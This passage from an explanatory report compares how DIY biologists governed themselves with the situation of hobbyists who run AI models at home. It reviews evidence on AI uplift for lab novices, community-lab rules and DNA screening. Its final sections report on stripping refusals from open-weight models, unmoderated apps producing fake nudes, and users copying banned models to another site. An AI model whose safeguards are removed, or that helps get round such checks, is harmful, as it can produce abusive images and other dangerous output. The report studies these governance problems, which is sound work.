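Later work suggests that poor advice was part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It looks closely at the DNA-splicing task. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. An AI model should be able to help with that choice, because it requires no manual skill.

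Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent the original count implied.

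The 29 may have been more able than the others, so 41 per cent is probably too high for a typical beginner. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, and that newer models handled badly written questions better. These findings make a larger effect more likely in a future trial, but they come from a reanalysis of the old trial and don't show that beginners succeed more often with 2026 models. No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models.

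Studies of work done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent across a set of biology tests, but made no clear difference on one test that required long written answers. In a study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions. The odds that their instructions were feasible were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone.

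In the same report, AISI is more optimistic than Hong and colleagues about hands-on work. It says that beginners in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used AI more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates or comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to AI. AISI also found that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, which could help beginners with problems they can see but can't describe.

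Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

AI probably shortens the time an amateur needs to read, plan and choose materials, but the evidence that it speeds up learning the practical work is much weaker. Hong and colleagues also gave their participants a working laboratory and supplies, which most hobbyists would still have to find for themselves.

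### The dog with a cancer vaccine

In March 2026 many news outlets reported that Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, had used AI to design a cancer vaccine for his dog, Rosie. He had no training in biology but long experience with data and AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he made a plan with ChatGPT and used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes, to look for mutated proteins that a treatment could target.

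Professionals did most of the laboratory work. According to Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026), a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) read the tumour's DNA, the university's RNA Institute made the vaccine, and the University of Queensland gave it to Rosie under ethical approval. Fortune reports that the RNA Institute's director, Pall Thordarson, developed the vaccine from Conyngham's data in less than two months.

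Accounts differ on who analysed the DNA. Bioplatforms Australia, which supports the genomics centre, credits the centre with analysing the mutations. The Scientist reports that Conyngham told the university he could handle the data himself, and that he selected the protein parts for the vaccine. Both accounts could be true if the centre identified the mutations and he chose among them.

It is also unclear whether the vaccine worked. Haberler's *Yapay zeka desteğiyle Rosie için geliştirilen mRNA aşısı tümörü yüzde 75 küçülttü* (2026), a Turkish news report, says the tumour shrank by 75 per cent. But The Decoder (2026) reported criticism that there was no proof the vaccine was responsible, and that a conventional drug was the more likely explanation. Rosie received both treatments, so her case alone can't show which one shrank the tumour. Her cancer later progressed, and a vet euthanised her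 in July 2026.

A Chinese technology report, 凤凰网's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), says that the next personalised dose could not be ready in time, and that Conyngham has since founded a company, Gamgee, to develop such vaccines for other dogs. If the report is right, the delay was in manufacturing, which a chatbot could do little to speed up.

Conyngham could persuade or pay people with laboratory skills, so he did not need to learn them himself. Carlson had similarly bought his redesigned protein from a company. AI may make this route more common, since an amateur with a plausible design has something to offer a laboratory. But the people who do the work can still refuse. Before UNSW agreed to make the vaccine, Conyngham had identified an existing drug that looked suitable for Rosie, but its maker would not supply it.

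## How did DIY biologists govern themselves, and did it work?

The scientists who treated Rosie needed ethical approval, and a drug company turned her owner down. An amateur who works alone and pays for everything usually faces neither check. From 2011, DIY biologists tried to create their own checks, with codes of ethics, lab rules, free expert advice and a safety handbook. Nobody seems to have reported a serious accident in a community lab. The rules probably helped, but most hobbyists also lacked the skill to do anything very dangerous, and there were only a few thousand of them.

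### Two codes with three words on safety

In April 2009 iGEM, a competition in which students engineer organisms, stopped admitting amateur teams. The organisers cited liability for safety, according to *About DIYbio.org*, a history on the DIYbio group's website. DIYbio members responded by organising a safety working group, and in 2011 DIYbio held two congresses to draft a code of ethics.

Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and delegates from six North American groups met in San Francisco in July, according to the group's page *Codes*. Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, helped run the meetings. Only a handful of DIY laboratories existed in the United States and Europe at the time, according to his 2020 slides for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The delegates probably represented most of those labs, but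 hardly the 2,000 or so people on the mailing list.

The organisers wanted one code for the whole world but ended up with two. *DIYbio Code of Ethics* reproduces both, each less than a page long. Both commit hobbyists to transparency, open access, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North American code adds care for the environment and "tinkering", while the European one adds modesty, community, respect, responsibility and accountability. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (Erikainen, 2022) links the difference to American individualism and to European research policy, which strongly emphasised responsibility at the time. That may be right, but each code came out of a single meeting, so the difference could also reflect who attended.

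The safety principle in both codes is "Adopt safe practices." Neither code defines a safe practice, lists organisms to avoid or names anyone to judge a complaint. The European code calls for people to remain accountable for upholding it but doesn't specify to whom. DIYbio still presents both codes as drafts for others to adapt, and nobody has formally revised either since 2011.

The codes did spread. When Erikainen examined the websites of 88 DIY biology organisations in late 2019, many listed or linked to them. Others rejected such rules. Meredith Patterson's *Biopunk Manifesto* of 2010 borrowed from an earlier manifesto by campaigners for strong encryption, who had resisted government control of software like PGP. One New York group said on its website that its members "just like to trash rule books". Erikainen warns that a website is poor evidence of what people do in the lab, which applies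 both to groups that listed the codes and to those that rejected rules.

### Rules that a lab could enforce

Community labs' rules had more force than either code because the people who run the labs can refuse to let someone in. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) reports that most labs keep to Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers organisms that pose no significant risk to people or the environment. At least one, Counter Culture Labs in California, has allowed Level 2 work, which can involve moderate hazards.

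BioCurious, the community lab in Sunnyvale, has one of the more detailed sets of rules:

- Members must put every project and workshop to a safety group.
- They must tell the lab in advance about any material they want to bring in.
- They may not take samples from people or inject anyone with anything.
- They must leave genetically modified material in the lab where they made it.

Everyone who works at the bench also has to take a safety course, including people with years of laboratory experience. Jefferson and colleagues add that the lab keeps a list of approved organisms, and that its safety committee can change or reject an experiment that uses any other organism.

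Genspace, the Brooklyn lab, assesses each new member as well as each project. In December 2011 it recruited an outside board of academics, officials and people from industry to answer safety questions, The Scientist reported. The board also checked that the lab followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. Genspace followed them voluntarily, since the guidelines had not covered amateurs in 1976.

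Lab managers could not supervise what members did elsewhere. In the Wilson Center's 2013 survey of DIY biologists, 38 per cent of respondents worked in more than one place, and Grushkin and colleagues, who ran the survey, reported that some moved parts of their experiments between sites. This matters little while every lab involved sticks to harmless organisms, but it would matter more if some moved up to Level 2. A lab's strongest penalty was a permanent ban. A banned member lost access to good equipment and to people who knew how to use it, but kept any equipment they had at home.

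### Advice for people working alone

Hobbyists without a lab had no safety committee to ask. In January 2013, DIYbio and the Wilson Center opened a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert. People could send questions, anonymously if they liked, to a committee of volunteers, most of them university safety officers. A few members drafted each reply, which the service then published, as *How It Works* explains. The Wilson Center and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid the running costs.

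In 2014, someone asked how safe it was to do DIY biology alone and what education it required. The reply, *What requirements should I have to conduct safe and harmless experiments?* (2014), recommended staying with the lowest-risk organisms and Level 1 precautions. That is more useful than "adopt safe practices", but according to the closing notice on the *Ask a Biosafety Expert* page, the experts often knew little about a questioner's workspace, even though "context matters a lot".

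In the mailing-list discussion of the service's launch, *Ask a Biosafety Expert* (2013), Jason Bobe likened one suggestion to asking his doctor to skim his email. Another member asked what was wrong with a doctor answering a patient's emails, "besides liability/insurance". The service ran for several years and then closed because of the cost of liability insurance, according to Mehlman and colleagues. By 2023 they could find almost nothing to replace it for people working on their own.

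Later efforts focused mainly on labs. In the summer of 2019 Kuiken and Daniel Grushkin, a co-founder of Genspace, held a three-day biosafety "boot camp" with the main professional association for biosafety. That year the Global Community Bio Summit, an annual meeting of DIY biologists, adopted a *Community Ethics Document* with 12 principles, all phrased as questions. The one on accountability is "How will we hold each other accountable?" The 2011 codes had left that question open, and the 2019 document didn't answer it either.

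The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, which lab organisers and safety specialists released in October 2020, was much more practical. It runs to about 250 pages and recommends that each lab appoint someone to screen projects, a committee to support them, and outside experts for difficult cases. It also covers how to discipline members, from a cooling-off period to a ban. When Mehlman and colleagues reviewed it, it had no specific advice on CRISPR, because official bodies hadn't published any. It also had no guidance on whether to report a dangerous experiment by someone outside the reader's lab.

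### The FBI and the DNA suppliers

The FBI raided basement labs in 2004 and 2008 because it suspected they held dangerous chemicals. From 2009 it tried to get to know DIY biologists instead, sending observers to their meetings and labs. In 2010 Bobe joked about how many law-enforcement officials were on the DIYbio mailing list.

In 2011 and 2012 the FBI brought agents and hobbyists together at multi-day conferences, and it paid for people to attend the second. By 2013 most directors of American community labs had a contact at the bureau. Grushkin and colleagues thought these contacts helped both groups, because lab members knew whom to call about a suspicious visitor and agents were less likely to overreact to a false alarm. Both groups would have had more trouble noticing someone who never visited a community lab.

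Companies that make DNA to order are another check. In 2002 a laboratory in New York State showed that it had rebuilt poliovirus from mail-order DNA, and suppliers later began to screen their orders. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, voluntarily compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Officials and the industry both acknowledge that the screening has gaps. Many suppliers of laboratory materials also won't deliver to a home address, a problem Carlson ran into with his garage lab.

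At the start of 2026, no US federal law required suppliers to screen private customers' orders for synthetic DNA. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a stricter version within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. Both measures depend on grant money, as the NIH guidelines of 1976 did, so they don't apply to self-funded hobbyists. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with a similar aim early in 2026.

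### Who answered the survey?

Most of what is known about ordinary DIY biologists comes from the Wilson Center survey. Grushkin and colleagues ran the 26-question survey online between January and March 2013. They advertised it on the DIYbio message board, on the forums of community labs and hackerspaces (shared workshops for electronics and other hobbies), and through the movement's leaders. They received 359 responses, 82 per cent from the United States. They estimated that the community had 3,000 to 4,000 people, so roughly one in ten replied. Not everyone answered every question.

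The survey results were reassuring. Only 8 per cent of respondents, or 23 people, worked exclusively at home, and the rest did at least part of their work in a group space. In the two years before the survey, 12 out of 210 people had worked at Biosafety Level 2, mostly with human cells, and one respondent claimed to be working with pit vipers.

However, "group space" includes hackerspaces as well as ordinary university, company and government laboratories, where 28 per cent of respondents did some of their work. The 92 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that a community lab's safety committee oversaw nearly everyone.

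The survey was most likely to miss people who worked alone, because Grushkin and colleagues looked for respondents in places where hobbyists gather. If people who worked only at home were a quarter as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 26 per cent rather than 8, or about 900 people instead of 280 in a community of 3,500. The survey has the same problem with secrecy. Only 6 per cent said they preferred to keep their work private, but people who feel that way, especially anyone planning harm, have good reason to ignore a questionnaire.

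The answers on regulation are probably more reliable, since respondents had less reason to flatter themselves. Three-quarters opposed any additional government oversight at that time, but 43 per cent accepted it for the future. Some of those wanted the same rules for amateurs as for professionals, some wanted to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people, and others thought oversight should depend on how powerful the technology became. Most respondents had a stake in the hobby, so 43 per cent is surprisingly high.

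### The record so far

In 2023 Mehlman and colleagues wrote that community labs seemed to supervise their members satisfactorily and that there were "no reports of dangerous lapses". No serious accident in a community lab seems to have become public since.

That is good news, but nobody was keeping count. A self-funded community lab generally has no duty to report a small accident to a national body, and no such body collects reports of near misses. The people who have studied the movement most closely also tend to be involved in it. Grushkin helped found Genspace, and Kuiken worked on the codes, the survey and the boot camp. This gave them access that outsiders lacked, but also a reason to view the hobby favorably.

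A well-known forecast of disaster also failed. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress warned that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. No biological attack on that scale took place. But the warning was about terrorists in general, so its failure is weak evidence of how well amateurs behaved.

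Several episodes complicate the good record, although none of them seems to have caused serious harm.

During a livestream in October 2017, Josiah Zayner injected himself with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. Zayner has a doctorate in biophysics and runs The Odin, a company that sells gene-editing kits. The injection didn't work, and he later said he regretted the stunt. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, the head of a small biotechnology company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment in front of an audience.

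The Food and Drug Administration responded in November 2017 by stating that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, was illegal without its approval. By 2023 it had not acted against any individual hobbyist. In 2019, California's legislature unanimously passed a law requiring sellers of "gene therapy kits" to label them as not for self-administration, but *MIT Technology Review* found no product on sale that fit the definition. Both measures addressed sales, but people had been alarmed by a man using his own product on himself.

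In 2017, Bavarian authorities found bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics, in gene-editing kits from The Odin that should have contained only a harmless laboratory strain. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk to users to be low, and Germany stopped imports of the kit. A hobbyist trying to follow the rule about low-risk organisms could have broken it without knowing.

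**The glowing plant.** In June 2013 a Californian team raised almost $500,000 on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter to make a plant that glowed in the dark, and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The Department of Agriculture's rules did not cover the seeds, so people could have planted them anywhere in the country. Kickstarter soon banned genetically modified organisms as rewards, but the ban didn't apply to projects already under way. The seeds were never released because the team couldn't get a plant to glow brightly enough, and gave up in 2017. A professional company began selling a glowing petunia in 2024, after the department reviewed it.

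The most alarming discovery of an unlicensed laboratory involved a company that sold medical tests, not hobbyists. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside, the company was keeping laboratory mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous microbes. In January 2026 police and the FBI searched a Las Vegas house linked to the same operator. DIY biology's codes had nothing to do with this business, but the case is a reason not to rely on the absence of reports, since the inspector found the laboratory only because of a visible hose.

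### What happened during the pandemic

COVID-19 was the movement's hardest test, because thousands of people suddenly wanted to work on a dangerous virus. Many of them gathered on Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform that three DIY biologists had launched in 2019. By late March 2020, its discussion channels had about 600 active members. Wexler, Choi and colleagues read about 1,300 pages of these discussions and related documents, and interviewed 31 participants, for *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (2023).

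Safety worries came up almost at once, when some newcomers proposed collecting samples that might have brought the virus into their labs. On 11 March JOGL's chief executive suggested a biosafety board. By early April ten volunteers, including Kuiken and a former president of the professional biosafety association, had published 15 pages of guidelines. They could work this fast because most already knew each other and the community handbook was nearly finished.

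The board then had to decide whether it could forbid a project or only give advice. Some at JOGL wanted it to have the power to expel people who ignored its warnings. Most board members preferred to advise, because they doubted hobbyists would accept their orders, had no procedure for approvals or appeals, and worried about being liable if a project they had approved hurt someone. Liability concerns helped keep the board from having any real authority, after insurance problems had already closed the expert advice service.

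The guidelines reached people mainly through JOGL's grants. These were worth a few thousand dollars each, and applicants had to tick a box saying they had read the guidelines and would follow them. Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 project members. Nine knew about the guidelines, and eight of those nine had received a grant. The three who didn't know about them had no grant. But none of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines. Most projects never got far enough to need safety advice, and the few that did were led by experienced biologists who already followed similar practices. One board member thought that "probably everybody who needed them, knew".

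JOGL did turn one group away. RaDVaC, a collective that included professional scientists, had published instructions for a home-made COVID-19 vaccine, which its members took themselves. When it asked about joining the platform in late 2020, JOGL's leaders held a call with its members and did not take the project on. By then the board was no longer active, and nobody carried out a formal review. Two interviewees thought the guidelines had made it easier to say no, while another who was on the call didn't mention them. RaDVaC carried on without JOGL. Wexler and colleagues point out that excluding a group may leave it to work in isolation, with fewer people around to object.

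### When nobody answers the messages

All of these arrangements relied on volunteers, some of whom left. Mehlman and colleagues write that DIYbio.org essentially ceased operations in 2018, but the organisation says it launched a new directory of labs that year and overhauled it in 2026. Its August 2026 newsletter, *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026), carried the heading "We're Back" and reported corrections to out-of-date entries. A directory is useful, but it is much less than the meetings, codes and expert advice of the early years.

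Some of the activity moved elsewhere. Randall (2026), a co-founder of a community lab in Durham, North Carolina, told the DIYbio mailing list in May that the movement, at least in part, "just went local" rather than dying. His lab had eight or nine active members and had recently won two grants.

The decline was steeper in Britain. For *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada between 2020 and 2022. One British organiser placed the peak of the "craze" in 2016 and 2017. Labs in Manchester and Nottingham later closed or changed direction, and by 2022 only two community labs, in London and Cambridge, were registered for work with genetically modified organisms. Organisers blamed high rents, exhausted volunteers and the loss of members during the pandemic.

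Some groups still looked active online but no longer replied to anyone, and long-standing members called them "zombie spaces". Eireiner found dozens of unanswered messages from newcomers on their pages. Regulators had also written to groups and heard nothing back. A newcomer who gets no reply may give up or start at home without the training and supervision that made community labs reassuring.

### Why has so little gone wrong?

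At least five explanations fit the good record: shared norms, limited skill, supplier checks, contact with the police, and luck.

Community labs made safety a shared norm, and members who worked side by side could see what the others were doing. But the written codes contained so little that they can't have changed much by themselves. Many DIY biologists had also learned safe habits before they joined. In a 2021 survey that Eireiner cites, 76 per cent of respondents had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. If those habits are what kept people safe, universities deserve most of the credit.

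The evidence for *limited skill* is stronger. In the 2013 survey, only 45 per cent of respondents had recently put a gene into bacteria, and 13 per cent had synthesised one. The glowing-plant team failed despite having almost half a million dollars. Most of the COVID-19 projects stalled before safety became an issue. The people who went beyond what the movement approved of were often well trained, like Zayner and the scientists in RaDVaC, and the movement's norms did not stop them.

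*Supplier checks* and *police contact* are harder to judge because the people who have the evidence don't publish it. Suppliers know how many suspicious orders they have refused, and the FBI knows whether a tip from a community lab was ever useful. Mehlman and colleagues write that the bureau successfully monitors the hobby for bioterrorism, but they don't describe a case in which it stopped anything. Both checks may also have deterred people from trying, which would leave no record.

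*Luck* is a plausible explanation because the community was so small. If each of 4,000 hobbyists had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of no disaster in the ten years to 2023 would be (1 − 0.0001)^40,000, or about 2 per cent. The clean record is therefore good evidence that the yearly risk per person was lower than one in 10,000. But if the risk were one in 100,000, the chance of a clean record would be 67 per cent, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size.

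If only skilled people count, the relevant group is about 13 per cent of the 4,000, or 520 people. Even at the higher risk of one in 10,000 each per year, they would have had about a 59 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. The record so far is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if many more hobbyists became that skilled.

Better evidence could separate the explanations:

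| Main reason for the good record | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| Shared norms | Fewer near misses among members of community labs than among equally skilled people working alone |
| Limited skill | More incidents as amateurs become more capable, even where the rules stay the same |
| Supplier checks | Dangerous orders from amateurs that suppliers refused |
| Police contact | Cases in which a tip from a hobbyist led agents to stop something |
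| Luck | Near misses that ended well only by chance |

Much of this would require a confidential system for reporting near misses, like the one American pilots have used since the 1970s. DIY biology has never had one. On the existing evidence, limited skill and small numbers are probably the main reasons there has been no disaster. Lab rules are a more convincing explanation for the lack of reported ordinary accidents, such as infections and spills, though some may have gone unreported.

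### Britain, Germany and Canada

If strict laws were what kept amateurs safe, countries with looser rules ought to have had more trouble. Eireiner's interviews show how much the rules differ:

| | Canada | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Public Health Agency | Health and Safety Executive | Agencies in each state |
| Approach | Organises meetings and relies largely on self-regulation | Answers questions, otherwise waits and watches | Applies rules designed for conventional laboratories |
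| Genetic engineering at home | Hobbyists talk openly about home labs | Illegal outside registered premises | Illegal outside licensed laboratories |
| What hobbyists wanted | Access to research grants | Political recognition and money | Someone to contact, and simpler rules |

None of the three countries seems to have had a serious accident. Hobbyists in the stricter countries also did different things, so this doesn't show that strict laws are unnecessary. Several German interviewees said they had no need for genetic modification, and many of them grew mushrooms or worked on sustainable farming. In 2017 Germany's consumer-protection office had reminded amateurs that genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory could bring a fine of up to €50,000.

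Canada's approach gave the government the best view of what hobbyists were doing. The Public Health Agency held national meetings for them in 2016 and 2020, partly to find out how much risk they posed, and interviewees praised it highly. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive had no regular contact with the movement and relied on outsiders such as academics who studied it. German hobbyists often wanted to talk to a regulator but didn't know which one, and a few asked Eireiner for a name.

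Opponents of tighter rules often argue that such rules would drive amateurs underground. Eireiner found that hobbyists in Britain and Germany were more guarded about home experiments than Canadians were, and that some avoided the subject. They may have been hiding home labs or may have had none to talk about. Interviews can't show which, particularly since Eireiner recruited participants through events, labs and referrals, which people with something to hide would tend to avoid.

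### Licences, as in ham radio

Some people have proposed licensing as a middle course between self-regulation and a ban. George Church, the Harvard geneticist, suggested licences for amateur synthetic biologists. Mehlman and colleagues discuss requiring a licence to buy certain materials, using amateur (ham) radio as a model. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission oversees amateur radio licences, but radio amateurs run most of the system, with licensed volunteers writing the questions and giving the exams.

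DIY biologists could do something similar through a group of community labs. A hobbyist would take a safety course, pass a test and receive a licence that suppliers recognised. This would help honest amateurs, who have trouble getting deliveries, and it would reach people who work alone, whom the lab rules never reached. It could also suit the 43 per cent in the survey who accepted future oversight.

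However, breaking the rules is easier to hide in home biology than in amateur radio, where other amateurs can hear the offender's signal and often trace it. A licence for buying materials would also depend on suppliers' checks, so it would need the compulsory screening that the United States did not have at the start of 2026. And a test of knowledge would not have excluded Zayner, who would have passed it easily.

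DIYbio hoped to follow the codes and shared norms of other hobbies, including ham radio and rocketry, according to its *Safety* page. But the government also licenses radio operators, limits how high amateur rockets can fly, and controls their propellants. Mehlman and colleagues observe that no comparable hobby relies entirely on self-governance. They still think self-governance is adequate for DIY biology for now, provided the movement adds a voluntary review board and a duty to report dangerous experiments.

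Mehlman and colleagues take their most practical suggestion from rocketry, where the national association offers its members liability insurance. A review board could offer the same to hobbyists who submit their projects, which would give people working alone a reason to ask for advice. The board would also need insurance for its own experts. The last group of experts to answer hobbyists' questions had to stop when they could not afford it, so Mehlman and colleagues suggest paying for it with government grants or crowdfunding.

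## Could people who run AI models at home govern themselves in the same way?

AI hobbyists would find it harder to govern themselves than DIY biologists did, for several reasons. One is that they don't need regular supplies. A licence for DIY biologists would work through their suppliers, because a home lab keeps needing enzymes and DNA, but someone who has downloaded an AI model needs only a computer and electricity. AI hobbyists give each other good advice on protecting themselves, and a few companies can limit what hobbyists share, but hardly anyone can see what they do with a model at home.

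Six conditions helped DIY biology, and most are weak or missing for AI:

| Condition | DIY biology | AI at home |
|---|---|---|
| Others see the work | Members share a lab | People work alone on their own computers |
| A supplier can refuse | DNA companies screen orders, and many suppliers won't deliver to homes | A website can refuse to host a model, but one download is enough |
| Skills take a long time to learn | Most beginners fail at basic techniques for weeks | Running a small model is easy, and altering one is getting easier |
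| The community is small and has known organisers | 3,000 to 4,000 people in 2013 | Far larger, with many anonymous accounts |
| Members know the authorities | FBI agents met lab directors | Officials mostly deal with companies |
| Careless people harm themselves first | Often | Often true of AI agents, rarely of fake sexual images |

### Who can see what a hobbyist is doing?

Most DIY biology groups had a physical space, and only 14 of the 88 organisations that Erikainen examined existed purely online. AI hobbyists meet mainly on forums and run their models alone. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) strongly supports open models but describes them as a source of innovation that "we largely have no visibility into".

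Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, is the nearest equivalent to a shared lab. It hosts files to download and small apps that let visitors try a model in a web browser. These apps don't run on the visitor's own computer, so someone else could check the requests.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that hardly any of the image apps it examined had safeguards. The watchdog group tested nine of the most prominent image-editing apps on a picture of a person who did not exist, and seven produced a fake nude after one plain request. In a wider audit, only 3 per cent of apps showed any sign of checking the images they produced. Senator Margaret Hassan noted in a letter to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), that the audit covered nearly 500 apps and that none of them checked incoming requests.

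AI Forensics also put its own image-editing apps on the site, without advertising them for sexual content, and monitored the requests. Sexual requests made up 73 per cent of the total, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

These visitors were probably not typical AI hobbyists. People who want fake nudes have fewer other tools than people who want to brighten a holiday photo, so they may go looking for an unmoderated app. Still, the audit shows that a shared online space doesn't create supervision by itself. Hugging Face has no equivalent of the person who is usually in the room at a community lab, so somebody has to build the checks.

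Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some app makers' safeguards but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan images across the whole site. A week after publishing its audit, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests apps to find those that can make fake nudes. The prototype suggests that the company could have done more, though it doesn't refute the company's statement, since testing an app is easier than checking every request. Neither testing apps nor checking requests would reveal what people do with a model after downloading it.

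### What the hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face's rules ban sexual content made without consent, all sexual content involving minors, and models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can appeal. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has similar rules on abusive images and judges each project in context, including how its makers set it up and market it.

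Some of Hugging Face's enforcement resembles a community lab's. In *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee, no-mad, told an app's owners that the site had flagged their gallery after a private complaint. They could still edit the app, and the employee offered to reinstate it once they had removed the material or added safeguards. Users can also complain publicly, because reporting a model or app through the site starts a discussion that other users can see and join, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page.

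At other times enforcement has been patchy. In July 2025 journalists sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one that appeared to show an actress as a teenager. The company removed only some of the models and did not ban the people who had uploaded many of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site hosted others marketed for the same purpose, and that the creator of the deleted model still had several models without safeguards there. The company did not explain why it had removed only one. Its rule depends on what a model was designed for, which is hard to judge when a model has lost its safeguards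 but can still do everything it could before.

### When payment companies refused

Payment companies have had more effect on Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models. Civitai stopped taking credit cards on 23 May 2025 because its payment processor had cut it off, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. That month the site also banned models designed to imitate real people, because of both payment companies' demands and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would make non-consensual pornography significantly harder to produce, at least for a while.

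In July a second site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. OctoML, which had supplied Civitai with computing power, had earlier stopped doing business with it after a 404 Media investigation. So AI hobbyists do have suppliers who can refuse to serve them.

But Civitai's users organised effectively to undo this safety rule. The site had given some notice of the ban, and volunteers coordinated on the chat service Discord to save copies of the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that they had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A public search tool helped people find the copies.

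Card companies probably have less influence over Hugging Face, which offers free accounts and which investors had valued at over $4.5 billion even before Nvidia bought it in 2026. Card companies also choose their own targets. They acted on pornography, which can embarrass them or get them into legal trouble, but they might not notice a free model that is good at something more dangerous.

### Licences that forbid some uses

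Some developers attach conditions to the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that licences allowing almost any use were losing ground to licences with an acceptable-use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. Many smaller models come with no stated terms. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 32 per cent specified a licence. Both findings can be true because a few popular models account for a large share of downloads.

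A licence gives a developer grounds to complain, but someone first has to notice the breach. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing, because it broke the terms of the software behind it. 404 Media found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face could act only because somebody had published the model, so a hobbyist who breaks a licence at home and publishes nothing is unlikely to be caught.

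Licences are therefore more useful against companies, which are easier to identify and take to court. For hobbyists, they work much like DIY biology's codes, by stating what the developer considers acceptable.

### Too many people, and not all of them want safeguards

It took only a few meetings to draft DIY biology's codes. AI hobbyists are too numerous for that, though nobody knows how many there are. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted more than three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Many of those downloads came from companies and automated systems, and one person can download many models.

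10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) offers a better comparison. It counted models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, using a keyword search and an AI model to sort the 17,727 results from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 such original models from at least 1,055 accounts. There were more than a quarter as many accounts as there were DIY biologists of every kind in 2013.

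The totals are rough because nobody checked the AI model's sorting, and the researchers did not measure how often it was wrong. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels of this kind in July 2026. That count does not separate originals from copies, so it can't be compared directly with the 3,471.

Lack of skill was also a weaker barrier than in biology. For most of the period 10a Labs studied, people published about 89 original models without safeguards a month. In late 2025, removing safeguards stopped requiring specialist knowledge, and the average over the next four and a half months was about 338. The number of accounts publishing these models rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Because the technique became easy so quickly, AI hobbyists didn't have the years that DIY biologists had to develop safe habits while learning difficult techniques.

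AI hobbyists also disagree about whether safeguards are good. Both of DIY biology's codes treated safety as a shared aim, but some people who run AI models at home regard a model's refusals as "censorship". The developer of one tool for removing refusals used that word, and he told Stokel-Walker that removing them simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

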